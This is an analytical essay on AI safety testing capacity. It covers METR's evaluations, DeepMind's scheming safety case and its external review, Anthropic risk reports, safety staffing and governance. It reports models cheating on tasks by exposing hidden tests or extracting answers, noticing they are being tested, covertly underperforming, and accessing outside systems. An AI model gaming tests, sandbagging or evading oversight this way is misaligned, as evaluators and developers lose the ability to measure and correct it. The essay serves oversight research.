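
METR could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated so often. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed details of the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

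The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

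Cheating inflates a score, but people can often catch it by reading what the model did. It is harder to correct for a model noticing that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in use, or hide an ability. METR observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not report how often it occurred. Even a precise rate would include only the cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions the test.

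The rule of three fails here because it assumes that trials resemble use. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3,000 clean trials put no upper limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A better test result could then mean that a model is safer or that it is better at hiding its behaviour.

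### How much of the work AI can do

The main reply is that AI can do much of the testing and improves along with the systems under test. Developers and evaluators already use AI widely for this. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one model plays users and software in conversations with the model under test, while another scores the transcripts. OpenAI monitors its models' internal work extensively, and METR credits this monitoring with uncovering several incidents. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for that summer, this caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose.

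Companies can also automate the review of their products. Citing internal documents, NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments for new products and features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. Such a system relies on sorting cases correctly, because if a team misunderstands a risk and describes its product as routine, a specialist who might have noticed the mistake may never review the product.

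When a test already exists and software can check the answer, AI can run a thousand trials overnight, repeat last month's tests on a new version, and pick out suspicious passages from more text than any team could read. AI also makes it easier for outsiders to check published results. For example, it wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data.

METR's 1,000 runs should take about a day in theory, but an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. Staff also have to set up access, find agent software that suits the model, repair broken tasks, restart failed runs and review possible cheating. Making the runs instant would therefore save about a day.

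Designing new tests still depends mainly on people. METR asked models to design evaluations, but its researchers scored none of them as useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. If that improvement continues, test design may not delay testing for much longer.

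AI also speeds up the development of the models that need testing. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

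If development and the automated part of testing both became twice as fast, testing would still fall behind. In the earlier example, a developer has a new model every 60 days and each check takes 90, which is enough work for one and a half teams. If AI could do 60 of those 90 days of work twice as fast, and the other 30 still needed people, each check would take 60 days. But if models also arrived twice as often, one every 30 days, the developer would need two full teams. To manage with one and a half, it would have to cut each check to 45 days, which means doing the 60 days of automated work four times as fast, in 15 days.

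### Checking the automated checks

An automated judge can flag honest runs and miss cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and staff to flag runs that may involve cheating. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. This corrects false alarms but does not reveal cheating that was not flagged. To estimate how much cheating a judge misses, testers can have people read a random sample of the unflagged runs, or plant known examples and count how many the judge flags.

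The rule of three applies to the judge too. A judge that catches all 300 planted examples could still miss up to 1% of similar cases, and it may do worse on kinds of cheating that the examples don't cover. METR's autumn *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on measuring how effective automated monitors are and how their effectiveness changes with scale.

A judge may also share the weaknesses of the model it is judging, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. It may even underperform covertly. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to an account of GPT-6 Astra doing this on safety research tasks. A developer that used such a model to build or grade its tests could get both weak tests and good scores. Developers could reduce this risk by using a model from another company and having people redo part of the work without seeing the model's answers, but redoing the work takes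 up the skilled time that automation was supposed to save.

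## How safety arguments are written and reviewed

Google DeepMind's safety case, published in May 2025, and the outside review that followed show how a developer argues from test results to a safety claim and how much work it takes to check that argument.

### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's safety case on scheming concerns the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Almost a year later, Stephen Barrett and five other reviewers described and criticised the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

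DeepMind's top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", or in other words even if it had the wrong aims. DeepMind therefore did not have to prove that the model's aims were good, which is a harder problem. It only had to show that the model was too weak to do serious damage with bad ones. Two further claims support this:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth (acting without its overseers noticing) at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic situational awareness (knowing what it is and how people are using it).
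- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

With $H$ for the ability to cause severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for situational awareness, the argument is

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

In this bare form, the conclusion follows if both supporting claims are true. Because the model only has to lack one of the abilities, DeepMind could be wrong about the other and the conclusion would still hold.

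DeepMind based its claim about what a model would need on published research and its own analysis of three threats, which were sabotage of code, of research and of company decisions. It also compared the model to an employee, reasoning that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. It based its claim about what Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks on evaluations, using tasks designed to stand in for the two abilities. DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

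### What six reviewers found

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for critical systems. Its goal is to leave no credible doubt that could overturn the conclusion. Reviewers go through the argument step by step and write down every such doubt, which they call a defeater. The author then has to remove each defeater or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so the team was not neutral about the method.

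The team members first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, checked the studies DeepMind cited, and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the evidence does not justify deployment.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had never defined "severe harm" in the case, so nobody could tell which events the top claim ruled out. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

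DeepMind also did not describe the system that the case covers. When employees use a model as an agent, it comes with tools, memory, access rights and monitors. The reviewers sketched such a system with 11 components, and DeepMind's evaluations had tested only one of them, the language model. The other components can add to the model's knowledge and abilities. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android.

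Little more than one short paragraph supported the comparison with employees. Barrett and colleagues challenged it by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Knight's loss is less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only the CrowdStrike case is a counterexample. Neither accident involved sabotage, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to show that ordinary controls sometimes let through a change that causes severe harm.

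One counter-case concerns organisational safeguards. DeepMind's case included only tests of the product, while aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also require evidence about how a company develops its product and manages safety.

The reviewers also asked how much the test results prove. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which can be written as a ratio:

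$$\frac{P(\text{poor results} \mid \text{ability absent})}{P(\text{poor results} \mid \text{ability present})}$$

Suppose a model without the ability does badly on the tests 95% of the time, and a model with it does badly 5% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 19, so someone who started at even odds would be 95% sure after a bad result that the ability is absent. But if the tests don't resemble real work closely, or the model underperforms on purpose, a model with the ability might do badly half the time. The ratio would then be 1.9, and the same person would be only 66% sure.

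The reviewers did not publish numbers like these, because the probabilities would be subjective and the tests overlap. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacks the abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks them in real use.

How serious these gaps are depends on what the document was for. A missing description of the deployed system is a modest fault in a research paper, but it is reason to send the case back if the document is meant to support a release decision. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, but could not establish whether DeepMind had used it to make one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short document describing the model, cites the case. In its safety framework, the written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold, DeepMind calls its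 approach to misalignment exploratory.

The reviewers also found the case's top claim clear, its evaluations thoughtful and its argument well laid out, and they commended DeepMind for making the evaluations public. The case was more open about its structure and possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. The reviewers saw its gaps as typical of the field.

The review came out in April 2026, long after the four months that DeepMind had given its case were over. Even a review that started on the day of publication would have taken three of those months.

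### The reviewers one developer would need

Suppose a developer releases six models a year and writes a separate case for each of four risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, scheming and automated AI research. If each review takes four person-months, as this one did, the yearly load is

$$6 \times 4 \times 4 = 96 \text{ person-months}$$

or eight people working full time. The total changes a good deal with the assumptions:

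| Assumption | Person-months a year | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Every review takes four person-months | 96 | 8 |
| Half the reviews cover minor updates and take one person-month | 60 | 5 |
| Every review needs a second round, half as long as the first | 144 | 12 |

A second round of review is likely if reviewers find anything serious. Barrett and colleagues completed only one round, and their only contact with DeepMind was a clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft at the end.

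The reviewers spent part of their time reconstructing what DeepMind had not supplied, including the threshold for harm and the description of the system. Many of the problems were apparent on the first reading, especially to the more experienced reviewers. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A developer could therefore reduce the work of review by supplying complete documents, although reviewers would then have more to check.

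Eight reviewers is not many for a company that spends billions on computing, but the whole industry would need far more. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks. At eight reviewers each, they would need 96 people who together understand safety engineering, machine learning and evaluations. That is probably an overestimate, since few of those companies release six frontier models a year. Training can also add to the supply of reviewers, as some of Barrett's team had never worked on a safety case before.

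As with testing, hiring more people adds capacity without necessarily making each review faster, so reviewers may have to start before training ends.

### When the argument should begin

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI researchers mostly treat a safety case as something to write once a system is finished. In older industries, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. Frontier developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a model is safe because they looked for problems at the end of development and found none.

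A safety case that began earlier would include decisions about training. For instance, a developer might limit what a model learns about chemical and biological weapons. Managers might also consider beforehand whether to build a model that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

Supporters of AI safety cases cite the long use of safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues also argue that this history lends no credibility to AI safety cases if developers leave out the practices those fields depend on. They accept that much of the testing is rigorous and could form part of a proper case.

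*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that frontier safety cases consider a model's dangerous abilities separately from any particular place of use. It proposes a case for the whole system, in which the argument about the model is one part. One example is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis, where one hazard is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The clinical argument that this will not happen has to connect to the technical argument that training penalised the model for such recommendations. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot write the clinical part, so a hospital would still have work to do even if the developer's case were perfect.

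Developers reply that their systems do not yet allow the rigour of older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed. Buhl and colleagues also see flexibility as an advantage, since each developer can choose the methods that suit its system.

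The reply makes a fair point about certainty, but it does not justify waiting until the end to start writing the safety argument. A developer that cannot predict the result of a training run can still write down beforehand which results would make it stop.

OpenAI's September guidelines call for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning continues. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The company had paused its largest planned run in August after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

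*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process for writing and reviewing safety cases for training runs. The training team writes a case that explains how it trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond to the report, and then senior leaders, each of whom has a veto, review the case. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI also has to be ready to pause every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. Auditors should get enough access to check what the case says.

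This ties the case to a decision that is still open, which DeepMind's case did not clearly do. It still covers less than Feakins and colleagues ask for, because a model has already learned most of what it knows from text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI describes the guidelines as early and was still implementing them when it published them.

The dissent report also depends on employees feeling free to criticise a colleague's project. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Jasmine Wang had co-led the company's safety case programme. This is only one side of a dispute, but if they are right, the dissent reports will be milder than they should be.

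### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. These reports serve much the same purpose as a safety case, because in them Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of harmful autonomous action by its models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it together with a review by two of its own staff and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

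A review from May 2026 shows that a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is poor. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents, answer options that were too coarse, and a problematic framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

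On the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of what had emerged since the release, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Months without a reported disaster are evidence of safety, but that evidence isn't available at release. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

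These reviews have also come late. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its report on the model's sabotage risk is dated six days later. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on 12 March. METR was fairly positive and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. The review of the research argument followed on 8 May, 92 days after the model's release. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither Anthropic's sabotage report nor METR's review covered.

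The delay was longer for Anthropic's August report, which runs to 186 pages. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low. Anthropic had judged that the models had not crossed its early-warning threshold, but METR thought they plausibly already had. This warning came almost four months after 15 July, which left much less time to prepare.

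METR's access to Anthropic has improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

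Anthropic can still remove confidential details. It said it redacted parts of METR's assessment of AI-accelerated research to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

Anthropic says evaluators should be independent of the company they assess, which rules out holding its shares. But the METR team uses hardware and office space that Anthropic provides, and access that Anthropic chose to give. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, notes that the arrangement raises questions about independent oversight. METR disagreed with Anthropic in May and November, which is some evidence that it has remained independent so far.

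### How a safety case becomes paperwork

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. Regulators would set goals, and the companies that knew the technology would work out how to meet them and show that they had. Other British industries adopted them after major accidents of their own. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases but warn that these can become a bureaucratic exercise without the right attitude to safety.

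The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft already had a safety case. The Nimrod Review, an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found in 2009 that the people who produced the case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the case as paperwork, left many hazards unresolved and missed the danger of the fire. An independent adviser supported the work without having read the manufacturer's reports, so having an outside reviewer did not prevent these failures.

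Several features of the AI reviews would make this kind of failure less likely. Barrett's team set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They also recommend that reviewers list the hazards themselves before reading the developer's list, which keeps reviewers from simply adopting the assumption that a system is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

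Reviewers also need to see the evidence behind the summary, and the developer has to answer their objections while it can still change its decision. OpenAI's requirement that the training team respond to a dissent report would achieve the latter if the leaders who hold the vetoes read both the report and the response. METR's right to publish its conclusions also helps, because a developer that ignores an objection may later have to explain why.

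Finally, developers should state in a case what would end it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers reassess a case whenever they update the model, its abilities increase sharply, they put it to a new use, or they learn of a new threat. DeepMind's four-month limit was informal and not tied to any of these events. If a case listed them as conditions for reassessment, giving the model new tools in the second month would trigger a review, even if the developer had not planned one until the fourth.

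## How many people do safety work

The people who could test new models and review safety cases come from a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in the other areas.

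### Two counts and their methods

The author listed the organisations known to work on AI safety and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and published work. Each final figure was an "intuitive guess". The technical list has 67 active organisations and 604 people. It mostly leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety.

Some readers thought the count in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was too low. One commented that it missed dozens of organisations that do at least some safety work. Another noticed that the author had also raised the estimates for past years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a wider definition that includes researchers at major developers and universities. Its estimate is "several thousand people", according to EA Crux Project's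 *Safety Research & Resources*.

The other widely repeated count covers only developers. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the underlying figures a "rough estimate". *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, lists about 373 full-time safety workers among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat notes that Olson did not disclose the counting method or define a safety role. The counts range from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to a reported two or three at xAI.

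### What counts as safety work

The two counts differ most for OpenAI. The 2025 analysis counts 15 technical safety researchers and 10 people in governance there, while Mentat's 2026 figure is eight times as high. Hiring may explain some of the difference, but different definitions probably explain more. The 2025 analysis includes teams that work full-time on technical safety research or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. An engineer who builds misuse filters would not qualify, though a count of "safety roles" could easily include one.

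A hypothetical developer with 4,000 employees shows how much the definition matters:

| Kind of work | People | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Research on misalignment and interpretability | 40 | 1% |
| Evaluations and safety cases | 20 | 0.5% |
| Product safety, such as misuse filters | 60 | 1.5% |
| Content moderation | 120 | 3% |
| Security | 80 | 2% |
| Policy | 20 | 0.5% |
| All of these | 340 | 8.5% |

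This company could truthfully say that either 1% or 8.5% of its staff work on safety. The row with 20 people matters most for assurance, because those people produce and check the evidence for a release.

Real figures for that row are scarce. The 2025 analysis puts only three organisations in its evaluation category: AISI with 50 technical staff, METR with 31 and Apollo Research with 19. Together, these 100 people make up a sixth of the technical field. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out SecureBio and EquiStamp. If 12 developers each needed eight full-time reviewers for their safety cases, as in the earlier estimate, reviewing would leave almost none of the 100 free to run tests.

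### Growth of the field and of the developers

The yearly growth rate between the two estimates is

$$g = \left(\frac{N_{2025}}{N_{2022}}\right)^{1/3} - 1$$

| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The analysis itself reports slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates come from curves fitted to data for 2010 to 2025, which assume that every organisation had its present size from the day it opened. Google DeepMind therefore appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010. This assumption inflates the headcounts for the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

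The table overstates growth because the 2025 list is more thorough than the 2022 list. The technical organisations on the 2025 list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 people at their listed sizes, well above the original estimate of 300. Growth from 386 to 604 is 16% a year. That is probably too low, since some of the older organisations must have grown, so a rate between 16% and 26% seems most likely for technical staff.

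AI developers have grown faster. One reader of the analysis quoted figures of about 300 employees at OpenAI in 2021 and 3,000 in 2025, or growth of 78% a year, and guessed that research on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 by the end of the year.

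Many of the new employees will sell AI rather than build it. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related work made up 31% of open roles at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Job postings may not match a company's current staff, but they suggest that safety's share of total staff could fall just because the sales force is growing. Hiring more salespeople doesn't increase the number of models evaluators have to test, although it does bring in customers with new uses for existing models.

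The number of safety staff is more informative when compared with the amount of work due. Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees in early 2026 and said it launched more than 30 products and features in January alone (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*). Most of those launches probably needed little checking, but frontier models need much more, and they are changing quickly. The technical safety field took about three years to double, while at the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would double ten times in three years. Staff don't have to grow that fast, because AI can do part of the testing, but each person has to cover far more than before.

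### Safety's share of published research

Researchers can estimate a company's priorities from its publications without knowing anyone's job title. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. An AI model estimated from each title how likely the work was to concern safety, and Finke then estimated how each company's share of safety research had changed over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

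The measured decline at Anthropic may be an artefact of where the program searched. A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the program did not search. If safety researchers increasingly posted there, the measured share would fall even if they did as much work as before. The comparison with DeepMind is also unreliable, because DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its chatbots.

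A more basic objection is that developers rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 180 capabilities projects, and publishes all the safety projects but only 20 of the capabilities ones. Safety would make up half of its publications but only a tenth of its research. If the company then became more secretive about capabilities, it would appear to be turning towards safety. Finke's data are therefore better evidence of what companies choose to publish than of how they use their staff.

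Computing power would be a useful third measure. The AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, but that figure is the value of a national programme and doesn't show how much computing goes into testing models. A developer could give a clearer picture by publishing the share of its computing that it uses for evaluations.

### Staff in public bodies

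AISI is the largest of the government testers for which figures are available. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100 employees in May 2026. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, and funding of £66 million a year. The 2025 analysis counted 75 people there in all, so either AISI has grown quickly or the analysis undercounted it.

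A few skilled people can find serious flaws. AISI's red team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, according to the New York Times. But showing that such failures are rare takes far more staff time.

The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is far smaller. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that Britain's AISI had more than three times as many staff and almost six times the funding. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The two ratios differ mainly because Transformer added half of a $10 million loan to the yearly $10 million from Congress. Even with the loan, the think tank IFP considers the budget too small for CAISI's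 duties. By November the centre had changed its name, lost staff and had no permanent leader.

The EU AI Office, which enforces the European rules for general-purpose models, employs more than 140 people, but only a little over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had a combined staff of 71 in August 2026, and that the European Commission expected about 40 more posts in 2027.

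If the Commission fills every post, the two units will have about 111 people. The policy organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The shortfall is probably larger than 49, because the compliance unit also has other work. The posts may also be hard to fill. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds of hiring and has well over 100 responsibilities.

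### Pay and movement between employers

Public bodies compete with AI developers for the same people and pay them much less. The AI Security Institute (AISI) offers red-teamers £65,000 to £145,000 in an advertisement titled *Expression of Interest*. The upper figure is about $195,000, and the New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year would earn about a tenth of that at the top of AISI's range. AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension, which is generous but closes little of the gap.

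Besides money, the obstacles include rigid promotion structures and slow security vetting, according to Wallich, an interviewee in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. An expert who has just arrived from California may therefore be unable to discuss the most sensitive findings.

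AISI has nonetheless attracted senior people from the developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to become a research director and later chief scientist. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by the time the New York Times interviewed Hogarth, its value could soon have reached $900 billion. Few candidates will face a choice that expensive, but many employees of AI companies hold shares, and an evaluator that insists on independence has to ask them to sell.

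People also leave safety jobs, both at companies and in government. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as head of CAISI. Headcounts can understate the harm of losing a few senior people, because junior researchers depend on them for supervision.

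Irving is leaving too, for family reasons, and plans to start a non-profit research organisation. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* argues that safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies, partly because they favour work that needs full access to the most capable models, and partly because of groupthink. Irving stands to benefit from the case for independent research, but used to hold the opposite view, and now calls it "a bad take". If the argument is right, ten more people could add more at an outside organisation than on an existing company team.

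### Work that headcounts miss

Developers can object that much of their safety work happens in ordinary engineering teams. If 1,000 engineers each spent half a day every two weeks on safety, they would do as much safety work as 50 full-time staff, more than the 40 that the 2025 analysis counted at Anthropic. Its author accepts that people who sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the real total.

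Such work is more valuable for fixing problems than for assurance. An engineer with half a day can repair a flaw in a new feature, but can't spend three months looking for weaknesses in a safety case. Engineers would also often be checking their own work. So this objection is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 3.4%, but a weaker reason to think that a developer has enough reviewers.

Some people counted as safety staff also help to make models more capable. Training a model to follow instructions reliably can prevent accidents, but it also makes a better product. An evaluator who records where an agent fails gives the developer a list of things to improve. More safety staff could therefore mean that the next model arrives, and needs testing, sooner. This applies mainly to research and capability tests. Someone who reviews a finished argument for a release does little to speed up the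 next release.

Headcounts also don't show whether anyone has to act on what the staff find. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI, which is part of the department, appears to have tested the technology only days earlier, but Transformer reports that CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

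## What happens to safety objections inside companies

At frontier developers, the people who test a model can usually only advise, so they have to persuade someone more senior to stop a release.

### From a tester to the board

Suppose a tester at OpenAI finds that a new model can break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the finding goes into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, more tests, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. The chief executive or a designee then decides.

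The advisory group cannot block a release. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster" and that leaders can decide without it. Those leaders also appoint its chair and members, who serve one-year terms. The group should keep its recommendations as "non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk, so a member who wants a long delay has to show that nothing less disruptive would work. The tester can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive details.

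This process covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It has no set way to handle objections about other problems, such as a chatbot that flatters its users.

The chief executive answers to the board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept control of the new company, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and the law professor Robert Bartlett told KPBS (2025) that he expected the committee to have a "pretty active role."

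The committee has used its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the committee has enough independence or staff. The members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone works for them full-time on oversight. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including Kolter, did not sit on the company's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Ten months later, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who was not on the company's board.

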